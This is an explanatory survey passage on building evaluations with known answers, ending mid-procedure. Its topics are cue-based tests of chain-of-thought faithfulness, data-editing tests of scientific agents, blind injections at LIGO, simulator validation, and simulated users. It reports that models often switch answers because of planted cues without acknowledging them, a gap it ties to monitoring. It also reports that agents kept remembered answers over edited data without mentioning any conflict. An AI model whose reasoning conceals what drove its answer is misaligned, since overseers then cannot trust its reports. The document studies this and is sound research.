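Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. An outsider normally can't check this, but an evaluator can plant a cue in the prompt that might affect the answer, then remove it to see whether the answer changes.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. Each model first answered a question without a cue. It then answered the same question with a cue pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced, and an LLM judge checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the cue:

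faithfulness rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the cue ÷ all influenced cases

There were 10,276 influenced cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Errors in the benchmark's answer key hardly matter, because the test compares the model's answer with its earlier answer and with the cue.

However, the measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how it is judged. The main judge found acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall, while a second procedure, which searched for keywords before consulting other judges, found it in 82.6%. For the professor cue, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas the main judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

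A single run without the cue is also a weak comparison, because models can give different answers to the same question. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. When the models tried these problems once more without the hint, they solved 59% of them, so many of the switches might have happened anyway.

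Repeated runs help estimate how often a cue changes the answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 3 of 20 runs without the cue and in 15 of 20 with it. The cue clearly has an effect, but about three of those 15 answers would probably have occurred without it, and nobody can tell which three. A model that doesn't mention the cue in those three runs has concealed nothing. Choosing a hinted answer that the model is unlikely to reach by accident reduces this problem. In one example from *CRoS* (2026), the hinted wrong answer is 0.24609375, which is harder to reach by chance than one of four multiple-choice letters.

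Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. They sampled 128 responses to each question and examined those that switched to the hinted answer. For one small model given the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 such responses mentioned the cue was close to 90%. For cues hidden in metadata or in visual markers, extra samples made little difference. The objection is a good reason not to call every chain of thought that omits a cue unfaithful. The omission still matters for monitoring, because a person monitoring a model will usually read only one response.

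### Changing what the data support

Some benchmarks give an AI agent a scientific question and a dataset, and score its answer against a key. A correct answer is supposed to show that the agent analysed the data, but the agent may already have known the answer. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data. Most of their questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in single cells. One question asks which of four genes was used as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The keyed answer is PECAM1.

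For each question, they preregistered a *reference statistic*, a calculation that identifies the answer the data support. In the tendon example, it is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value. They then made three edited versions of the data:

- The null version shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the donors. The statistic still selects PECAM1.
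- The withdrawal version deletes PECAM1, so the data no longer settle the question.
- The flip version swaps the values of PECAM1 and another of the options, PAX7, in every cell. The statistic now selects PAX7.

They recomputed the statistic on every edited file and accepted only edits that produced the intended result. The agent started from scratch on each version with the same prompt.

Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be decided by a statistic of this kind. Zhang and Li dropped four of those, almost a fifth, because the original data supplied with the questions did not support the answer in the key, which left 18. In one of the four, two cell types were tied. In another, the gene named in the key was missing from the files. In the other two, a different gene fitted the question better.

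Zhang and Li argue that editing is necessary because no single run can show where an answer came from. For any run on the original data, two different agents could have produced the same transcript and answer. If the data were edited to reverse the correct answer, one agent would switch to the new answer and the other would keep the old one. A grader who sees only the original run must give both the same score. Their argument implies that a single transcript cannot prove the source of an answer, but it can still provide evidence, for instance when the agent admits that it is answering from memory.

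They therefore combine three runs into one measure, *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA). Writing *a* for the agent's answer on a given version,

EGA = Pr[*a*(original) = key, and (*a*(withdrawn) ≠ *a*(original) or the agent reports that the data cannot decide), and *a*(flipped) = new answer]

The null version is left out of the formula and serves as a control. Sixteen runs by six agents on the tendon question show how the measure works:

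| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reports that the data cannot decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| 11 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Accuracy is 16 out of 16, but EGA is 3 out of 16, or 19%. The two runs in the middle row probably ruled out the other three genes, which are well-known markers of other cells. The eleven runs in the last row seem to have relied on recall. If the data were flipped, the benchmark would still give those eleven full marks and would give zero to the five that followed the data.

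Across 18 questions, with three runs each, three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Their EGA was 41%. They still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit when the evidence was removed, and they followed reversed evidence in 61% of runs. Random variation explains little of this, since answers on the null version matched the original answers 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the original data matched each other.

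Ranking the agents by EGA instead of accuracy also changed their order. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but had an EGA of 31%, while the least accurate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an accuracy of 87% and an EGA of 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA that requires the agent to report that something is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

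Agents might ignore the data because they can't analyse them or because they trust their memory more. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but with data it barely changed (94% against 91%). With the codes, the models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The models could evidently do the analysis and had often overridden the result.

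Keeping the textbook answer might be wise, since a biologist who saw PAX7 marking blood vessels would suspect a mislabelled file. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals only slightly more often (67%). The wording of the tendon question is also a problem, because which marker "was used" is a fact about a past study that no edit to the file can change. An agent that answers PECAM1 from memory is therefore correct. The low EGA is stronger evidence against the benchmark as a test of data analysis than against the agents.

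The answer format contributed too. Adding an option stating that the data were insufficient reduced credit for the old answer on withdrawn data from 77% to 31%, without reducing accuracy on intact data. All these percentages are rough because there were only 18 questions. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, followed 59% of flips, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 80%.

Knowing how an answer should change is useful even when the agent's answer is inaccurate. In one of four additional problems with computer-generated data, Zhang and Li swapped the case and control groups, which should reverse the sign of the result. Opus's estimate went from 1.87 to −1.87, while the true value went from 2.40 to −2.40. Both estimates scored zero because they were outside the benchmark grader's tolerance, although the agent's estimate had reversed exactly as it should.

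### Keeping the analysts in the dark

Zhang and Li did not tell the agents that the data might be edited. Physicists take similar precautions with human analysts. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff can test both the instrument and the analysis by physically moving the detectors' test masses to imitate a passing wave.

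Staff usually label the artificial signals they add to the data. In a *blind injection*, a few people add them secretly. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a round in which the analysts did not know whether the data contained any secret signals. This uncertainty is useful because analysts who knew a fake was present could keep searching until they found it, and could dismiss a real signal as the fake.

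The best-known case began on 16 September 2010, before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, scientists noticed a strong signal within minutes and alerted telescopes to look for an afterglow. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They knew the signal might be fake, but they wrote a paper announcing a discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal had been injected. Because they did not know this during the analysis, the exercise tested their judgement as well as their software.

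An earlier round lost part of this benefit. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the planted signal fell in a period of high seismic activity, which a data-quality filter excluded. The collaborations revealed the signal's details before the analysts had looked for candidates in the excluded data. The analysts already knew what the signal was when they followed it up, so the round could not show whether they would have found it unaided.

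The recorded answer for the 2010 injection was also wrong. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the answer in the envelope was a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. The injection team had used old software with an outdated signal model and a sign error at one detector, so the signal they injected was not the one they had intended. The analysts had described the injected signal correctly, and they recovered the right values once they allowed for the bugs.

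### Checking an edit

An evaluator has to check that an edit changed what it was meant to change and nothing else, left no sign that the input was edited, and resembles what occurs naturally.

An edit may have no effect. In software, where a changed line of code can leave the program's behaviour exactly as it was, this is called the *equivalent-mutant problem*. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) guards against it by keeping a planted bug only if the program then fails its tests. Even a failed test does not prove that the edit introduced a bug. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy circuits that were equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulation software. They were 5% of the original 120 pairs but accounted for half of all the bugs that the AI reviewers appeared to miss. Faults of this kind typically show up as a few items that most systems, including the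 good ones, get "wrong". An edit may also change too much, which is easier to detect with a null version, where the edit should make no difference. If answers vary more on the null version than across repeated runs of the same input, the editing process itself is affecting the answers.

Traces of an edit can be hard to spot. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents detected a swap by reading a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. Some files also contained precomputed summaries of the original values. The researchers removed the summaries and passed every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program, so that the versions differed only in the evidence. With published documents, the trace may be outside the file. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which inserts contradictions into manuscripts, acknowledges that a system could find the original online and compare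 the two. To detect such leaks, evaluators need to read transcripts as well as scores and look for successes that the supplied evidence can't explain, such as an agent reporting a swap without having analysed the values.

Comparing the same systems' results on edited and natural cases can reveal unnatural edits. Mahmud compared real bugs, written by language models, with artificial ones in the same 42 circuit designs. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap for AI code review, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.847 on artificial bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The artificial bugs were familiar, came one at a time and typically affected about five lines. Mahmud's comparison better isolates the effect of using artificial bugs because both kinds appear in the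 same designs. In the code review study, the real changes may also be harder to review for other reasons.

A very high score can be a sign that the planted errors are too easy to find. Litvak discarded a first set because the models found them too easily. But harder errors are not necessarily more like the ones in real papers, and nobody knows how often each type occurs there. A reviewer that catches 90% of altered statements and 30% of omissions scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but it would catch only 42% of the errors in real papers if four out of five were omissions.

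## Answers computed in a simulation

Evaluators can write a model of the world, choose its settings and let it generate the data. The simulated reference is the settings or a quantity calculated from them, so no instrument or expert has to estimate the correct answer. This is useful when a real test would be impossible or impractical. For example, nobody can build a person whose judgements follow a chosen psychological theory, and testing a robot thousands of times on hardware is slow and expensive.

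The correct answer is certain within the simulation, but the simulation may not resemble the system it represents closely enough for an AI's score in one to be evidence of how it would perform in the other.

### Where construction ends and simulation begins

A simulation calculates both the correct answer and the measurement, whereas a constructed reference, such as a phantom or a mixture of microbes, still goes through the real measuring process.

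This distinction came up in the published peer review of *Assessment of urban microbiome assemblies* (Gerner, Rattei and Graf, 2018). The paper compared programs that piece together microbial genomes from DNA swabbed in stations, trains and other public places in three US cities. Nobody knew which microbes the swabs contained, so the researchers identified as many bacterial reads (short stretches of sequenced DNA) as they could and replaced them with computer-generated reads from known genomes. They kept the reads they couldn't identify, which averaged 63% of the Sacramento data.

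They called the result a mock community. Serghei Mangul, a reviewer and the lead author of the survey of benchmarking techniques described earlier, objected that a mock community is a physical mixture of organisms in measured proportions, and that this was a "simulated gold standard". The authors changed the name throughout to "in silico (made on a computer) gold standards". The correction matters because a reader who sees "mock community" will assume that a sequencing machine processed the known organisms.

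Simulated data aren't always easier to analyse than real data, even though they may be less complex. The programs recovered 12 high-quality genomes from the altered samples and 44 from the originals, possibly because the reference genomes differed from the strains present. The same pair of programs did best on both, though on the altered samples it led by only five genomes to three.

An artificial nodule inserted digitally into a real lung scan is a similar hybrid. The scanner never imaged the nodule, so a program has to calculate how bright it would have looked, how blurred its edges would be and how much noise would cover it. The evaluator knows the nodule's position because it was placed there, but the visible evidence for it is simulated, so the test needs the checks for both constructed and simulated references. A physical nodule in a phantom may have the wrong shape, but the scanner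 supplies the blur and noise. An altered sentence in a manuscript avoids this problem because the AI reviewer reads the text directly, with no measurement to simulate.

Hybrids also retain any unknowns in their real data. In one of Gerner and colleagues' altered samples, the reconstructed genome of a skin bacterium included all the generated reads from its most abundant strain, plus ten times as many unidentified real reads. The real reads probably came from unknown strains of the same species, for which the researchers had no correct answer.

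### Checking the program against its equations

Engineers *verify* a simulator by checking whether the program correctly solves the intended equations, and *validate* it by checking whether those equations describe the world well enough for the purpose.

Testers can verify a program by running it on a problem with a known exact solution, but such problems tend to be simple. The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids this limit by having the tester pick a solution first and then calculate which problem it solves.

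Take a metal bar of length 1 with both ends at 0 degrees and a heat source along its length. In suitable units, its steady temperature *T* at position *x* obeys

−*T*″(*x*) = *s*(*x*)

where *s* is the heating and *T*″, the second derivative, describes how the temperature curve bends. The tester picks *T*(*x*) = sin(π*x*), which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Differentiating twice shows that the heating must be *s*(*x*) = π² sin(π*x*). The tester then gives the program this heating and sees whether it returns the chosen temperature.

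A standard program divides the bar into steps of length *h* and makes the temperature at each point equal to the average of its two neighbours plus *h*²*s*/2. With two steps, the only interior point is the middle. Its neighbours are both 0 and the heating there is π² ≈ 9.87, so the program returns 0.25 × 9.87 ÷ 2 = 1.234 instead of 1. Finer grids do better:

| Steps | Temperature in the middle | Error | Error if a bug makes the heating 2% too strong |
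|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.234 | 0.234 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 1.053 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 1.013 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| 16 | 1.003 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

In theory, halving the step in this method cuts the error to about a quarter, and the correct program's error falls at that rate. The faulty program's error is almost as small on the coarsest grid, but it levels off near 0.02. Testers therefore check how fast the error shrinks as well as how large it is.

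*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) verified a simulator of heat flowing through a plate against known exact solutions. The simulator matched the steady temperatures of single and layered plates to within 0.01% and the response to constant heating to within 0.5%, and its errors shrank at the rates that theory predicts. Passing such tests doesn't show that the simulated material exists.

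### Checking the model against the world

A widely used scheme by the simulation researcher Robert Sargent adds three checks to verification. Conceptual model validation checks whether the theories and assumptions are reasonable for the model's purpose. Data validity concerns the data used to build and test the model. Operational validation checks whether the outputs are accurate enough over the range of conditions in which people will use the model. Under this scheme, a simulator is valid only for a particular purpose. One that is good enough to choose between two tumour detectors may be too crude to estimate how many tumours each will miss.

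If evaluators can observe the real system, they can compare its behaviour with the simulation model's under several sets of conditions. If not, they can check that the model's outputs respond sensibly when the inputs change, and compare the model with other models, though both methods give weaker evidence.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), who draw on Sargent's scheme, used a simulated market to study what happens when benchmarks keep their questions private. This is the harder case, because nobody can observe the same market under both policies. Their market had six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator and the media. In the simulation, private questions narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers ran the market with language models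 making the strategic decisions and again with fixed rules, to see whether both produced similar patterns. Both versions share the same market mechanics, so agreement between them can't validate those mechanics. Dave and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses and acknowledge that the model's structure partly defines the gap they measured.

Comparison with other models can become circular. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies that used groups of language models to simulate human societies. Of the studies that reported enough to judge, only 36.1% compared their results with data from real societies. Many of the others used idealised mathematical theories instead. A simulation can match a theory of how opinions spread even if the theory is wrong about people. The language models may also have learned the theory in training. When six models were shown only the instructions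 given to the simulated people, they identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases.

### Recovering a known theory

Simulated references are especially useful for testing a method of discovery when the real answer may never be known. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built AUTO-PSYCH, a system of AI agents that designs psychology experiments, runs them online and writes theories to explain the results. Each theory is a program that predicts people's choices. In one experiment, participants see two sequences of coin flips and choose the one that looks more random. No psychologist knows the true program, so AUTO-PSYCH's theory can't be compared with it.

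The team therefore tested *model recovery*. They took a published theory out of the set that AUTO-PSYCH starts with and used it to generate artificial participants' responses. AUTO-PSYCH then had to work out the theory from those responses. The researchers measured its success by the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the predictions of the recovered theory and those of the true one:

RMSE = √(average of (recovered prediction − true prediction)²)

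They averaged over all possible stimuli, including those AUTO-PSYCH had not used, because a theory can fit the observed data without capturing the rule that produced them. The recovered theories were consistently closer to the truth than the best of the remaining published ones.

A language model might recover a published theory from memory, so the team also invented "alien" theories unlike anything in the literature. In one, a sequence seems more random the more heads it contains. Recovery was even better for these theories, which makes memory an unlikely explanation.

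A low RMSE means that two programs make similar predictions, though they may reach them by different steps. The artificial participants also followed a program of the kind that AUTO-PSYCH can write, and real people may not. When AUTO-PSYCH ran its coin-flip experiments on 359 people, its theories predicted their choices much better than the four published theories it started with, but nobody can calculate how far its own theories are from the truth. The recovery test makes it less likely that AUTO-PSYCH overlooked a good theory it could have written.

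### Giving an agent a flawed simulator

Weston and colleagues used one simulator as the world and gave an AI agent another as an imperfect model of it. The agent must measure how well a plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. It receives one set of measurements, can design up to four more experiments, and can fit its simulator to the results. The "real" plate is simulated on a grid four times finer than the agent's in space and time. In some tasks, the plate also has physics that the agent's simulator lacks, such as a glued joint that slows the heat.

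The agent reports a range for each property that it is 95% sure contains the true value. Because the true values are known exactly, Weston and colleagues can score each range by

interval score = width of the range + 40 × the distance by which it misses the truth

with both terms on a logarithmic scale, and lower scores being better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68–0.72 scores 0.025 and a vague 0.35–1.40 scores 0.60. A confident but wrong 1.15–1.25 scores 8.66.

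Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. When the supplied simulator lacked some physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94%. The other seven models' ranges contained it between 20% and 62% of the time. Every model had a good median score on control tasks, where nothing was wrong with the simulator, so missing physics was the main cause of the low rates.

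Astra's median error was about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its ranges were about as narrow as Opus's or narrower, so it didn't succeed by giving wide ranges. It often designed experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered, for example by heating the plate gently. At higher reasoning effort, Opus improved more than tenfold and was no longer measurably behind Astra at Astra's default setting.

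In a laboratory, it would be hard to tell whether an agent had reported a wrong conductivity because its simulator was flawed, its thermometer was faulty or its material was unusual. Here the researchers knew the flaw because they had chosen it. But every plate was simulated and its flaws came from a short list, so an agent that does well may still miss an unlisted problem in a physical sample.

### Two kinds of agreement

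When the real system can be observed, the most direct way to validate a simulation is to run the same AI systems in the simulation and in reality. The results can agree on which AI system is better, on how good each one is, on both, or on neither.

A common measure of agreement on ranking is Kendall's τ (tau). It takes every pair of systems and compares their order in the two settings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

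Five systems make ten pairs. If the simulation orders eight pairs correctly and two wrongly, Kendall's τ (tau) is 0.60. Spearman's ρ (rho) also compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical. The mean maximum rank violation gives more weight to ranking mistakes between systems whose real performance differs greatly, and is zero when there are no mistakes.

For absolute scores, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, uses the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which doesn't directly measure either kind of agreement. A simulator that added 30 percentage points to every success rate would still have a perfect correlation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the correlation can be unstable when the systems have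 similar real success rates.

### Robots in simulation and on hardware

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a digital copy of a cheap robot arm and its surroundings. Five policies (the programs that control the robot) attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in the simulation and on the physical arm:

| Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
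| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation as in the physical tests, but the simulation overstates their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points, with a mean bias error of 21. One reason is that the physical bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. Hickok concludes that the simulation can be used to compare policies but not to estimate their absolute success rates.

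The policies ranked in the same order in the simulation as on hardware, but the gaps between them differed. GR00T beat MolmoAct2 by 14 successes in the simulation and by 4 on hardware, and it trailed Galaxea by 5 in the simulation and by 13 on hardware. The perfect match in ranking was also partly luck, since one more success on hardware would have tied MolmoAct2 with π0.5.

Other simulators underestimate real success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were usually 7 to 14 points lower than the real ones, though the policies again ranked in the same order. Because the error can go in either direction, there is no standard amount to subtract from a simulated score.

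The ranking can also be wrong. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. The simulation ranked them correctly in eight, although its success rates were off by 31 points on average. In the ninth, the real rates were 40% and 35%, while the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. A rank measure that weights mistakes by the real difference would treat this as a small error, since the policies performed almost equally on hardware. But someone relying on the simulation would have thought the second policy was better by 36 points, when it was actually slightly worse.

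A simulator validated on some policies may also fail on others. SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, ranked policies well in its original tests. Hickok cites a later study of five policies, with 1,115 real trials, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the hardware ranking. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a τ of 0.60 for five policies in SIMPLER's environment.

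Agreement can also depend on the task. *X2Real* (2026) ran one policy on many tasks and found a correlation between simulated and real success of 0.96 on general tasks but 0.84 overall. The policy struggled in simulation on three tasks that needed precision. With only one policy, these figures show whether the simulation can predict which tasks are hard, not whether it can rank policies. On one task, success rates were high in both settings, but the robot succeeded in different ways.

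A robot can also complete its task unsafely. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MANIGUARD* that the robot broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of successful simulated runs, for example by spilling or tipping something. Safety results from simulation only partly matched those from physical tests, so a simulator that predicts success needs a separate check before anyone relies on it for safety.

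If some hardware trials are feasible, evaluators can use them to correct the simulated score. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 arrangements tested both ways, it succeeds 36 times in simulation (72%) and 26 times on hardware (52%). The simulation overstates success by 20 percentage points in these arrangements, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 50%. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a method of this kind needs 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone for a similar margin of error. Evaluators have to measure the correction again whenever the policy or the conditions change.

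### Simulated users and real people

Benchmarks for customer-service agents commonly use a language model to play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers and compared them with 31 simulated users, keeping the agent the same. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

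The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. They volunteered more details at once and complained less. Their style also differed from people's. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of the human ones. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human behaviour made the tasks harder, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions. In a small test, a prompt based on these findings brought some of the simulated users' habits closer to people's but moved the agent's success rates further from those it had with people.

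That study had only one agent in its main comparison, so it provides little evidence about rankings. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and nine AI assistants about mathematics problems or documents the people wanted to write. They had GPT-4o play the users and compared the resulting ratings with the human ones. Giving GPT-4o a profile of each person's knowledge and style raised the correlation (ρ) from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

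These figures probably overstate how well the simulated users can rank assistants. Each correlation covers 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, so a simulated user that found hard problems harder would raise the correlation even if it could not distinguish the assistants. The profiles also came from the same conversations as the human ratings.

*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) measured both kinds of agreement for nine systems that recommend films. The ranking from its better simulated user had a τ of only 0.37 with the ranking by human satisfaction. The study also compared absolute scores, measured as accepted recommendations per turn of conversation. Scores with simulated and real users differed by an average of 0.015, which is large given that the systems' average score with real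 users was only about 0.018.

Systems of similar quality are harder to rank. *AutoSim* (2026) compared its simulated ranking of search systems with one from the US standards agency NIST. For the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 in the 2023 data and 0.87 in the 2024 data, which means that 10 and 14 of the 15 pairs were in the same order as in NIST's ranking. Models that simulate users may also favour related models, including themselves. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how AI systems handle people's emotions, both models that played users gave themselves higher scores. With those scores removed, the two models' rankings correlated with human judgements at ρ = 0.82 and 0.70.

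An accurate average can hide errors that cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, each run five times with a simulated user, including three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate with the simulated user was therefore 50% by design, close to the 45.2% with participants from the United States. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs.

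Part of this gap may be due to chance, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases, and would then appear to improve with any new set of users. New simulated runs would have separated this effect from a real difference between simulated users and people.

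The result also depends on which people take part and which model simulates the user. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user's results were further from the second group's. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two equally good agents could therefore score about nine points apart if they were tested with different simulated customers.

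## Combining imperfect sources into one answer

When the cases are real patients rather than simulated ones, an evaluator can use a corroborated reference, which combines imperfect sources such as several radiologists' readings and a laboratory test. The evaluator needs a rule for combining the sources and an assumption about how their errors relate. Evaluators usually assume that errors are independent given the true answer, which means that among patients with a tumour, one reader is no more likely to miss it when another reader has missed it.

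### Votes and senior experts

If three readers are each right on 90% of scans and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 97.2%. With five such readers, it is right on 99.1%. Voting works less well when readers differ in skill. If one reader is right on 95% of scans and the other two are each right on 70%, the vote is right on only 88.9%, so the evaluator would do better to use the first reader alone.

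Two readers can also label every scan, with a senior expert settling their disagreements. Suppose each reader is right on 95% of 1,000 scans and their errors are independent. They then disagree on 95 scans, and the senior expert reads only those. If the expert is always right, the only errors left are the two or three scans that both readers got wrong. If the expert is right on 80% of the disputed scans, about 21 or 22 errors remain. Disputed scans tend to be hard, so the expert will probably be less accurate on them than usual.

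This procedure becomes biased if the AI under test is one of the two parties. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles on testing without a perfect standard, describe it as *discrepancy analysis*. The evaluator compares a new test with an imperfect reference and sends only the disagreements to a further test. Cases where the new test and the reference are both wrong never get a second look, and they count as successes. Using the earlier symbols, with *a* for the AI's error rate and *b* for the share of cases where both are wrong, even a perfect adjudicator gives

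measured accuracy = 1 − *a* + *b*

If an adjudicator reviews only the cases where the AI and the reference disagree, an AI that is right 95% of the time scores between 95% and 100%, depending on how many of the reference's errors it repeats. Evaluators can reduce this bias by also sending the adjudicator a sample of the cases where the AI and the reference agree, though Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it is not yet clear how well this works.

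### Either-positive and both-positive rules

A *composite reference standard* combines several tests by a rule fixed in advance. With two tests, the simplest rules call a patient positive if either test is positive, or only if both are. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, give an example from latent tuberculosis, which doctors can look for with a skin or blood test. In an economic model, the both-positive rule led to fewer people being treated than either test alone, and the either-positive rule led to more.

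The choice of rule changes the reference a great deal. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without it whom it clears. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, their errors are independent, and 100 of 1,000 people are infected:

| Rule | Infected people marked positive | Healthy people marked positive | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect AI |
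|---|---|---|---|
| Either positive | 96 of 100 | 88 of 900 | 52% |
| Both positive | 64 of 100 | 2 of 900 | 97% |

The perfect AI scores well on sensitivity under the both-positive rule, but 36 of its 100 correct detections count as false alarms. A composite can also be worse than the test it is supposed to judge. Doctors often diagnose one type of bacterial pneumonia by growing the bacterium from blood or sputum. Xie and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 studies that estimated that a urine test was more sensitive than this composite of cultures.

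The composite should leave out the test under evaluation. Otherwise the test is scored partly against its own results, an error called *incorporation bias*.

### Estimating the readers and the answers together

Unlike votes and composite rules, a *latent class model* takes into account how good each source is, which it estimates from the pattern of agreement. It treats the true answer as an unobserved, or latent, variable and finds the error rates that best explain the labels. The best-known one for combining labels is the Dawid-Skene model, which, according to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), began as a way to combine doctors' diagnoses.

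Each reader has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the reader gives each label for each true answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the assumptions that a reader's behaviour stays constant, that it depends on the item only through the item's true answer, and that readers' errors are independent given that answer.

Take three invented readers who look at 1,000 scans, half of which contain a tumour. Reader A is cautious, and finds 60% of tumours with false alarms on 5% of healthy scans. B and C each find 70%, with false alarms on 20%. The procedure uses none of these figures, only the counts in the fourth column:

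| A | B | C | Scans | Majority vote | Probability of tumour, round 1 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 148 | Tumour | 99% | 99% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 67 | Tumour | 85% | 94% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 67 | Tumour | 85% | 94% |
| Yes | No | No | 43 | None | 22% | 63% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 117 | Tumour | 79% | 84% |
| No | Yes | No | 118 | None | 16% | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 118 | None | 16% | 36% |
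| No | No | No | 322 | None | 1% | 6% |

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. Here it marks 399 scans as tumours.
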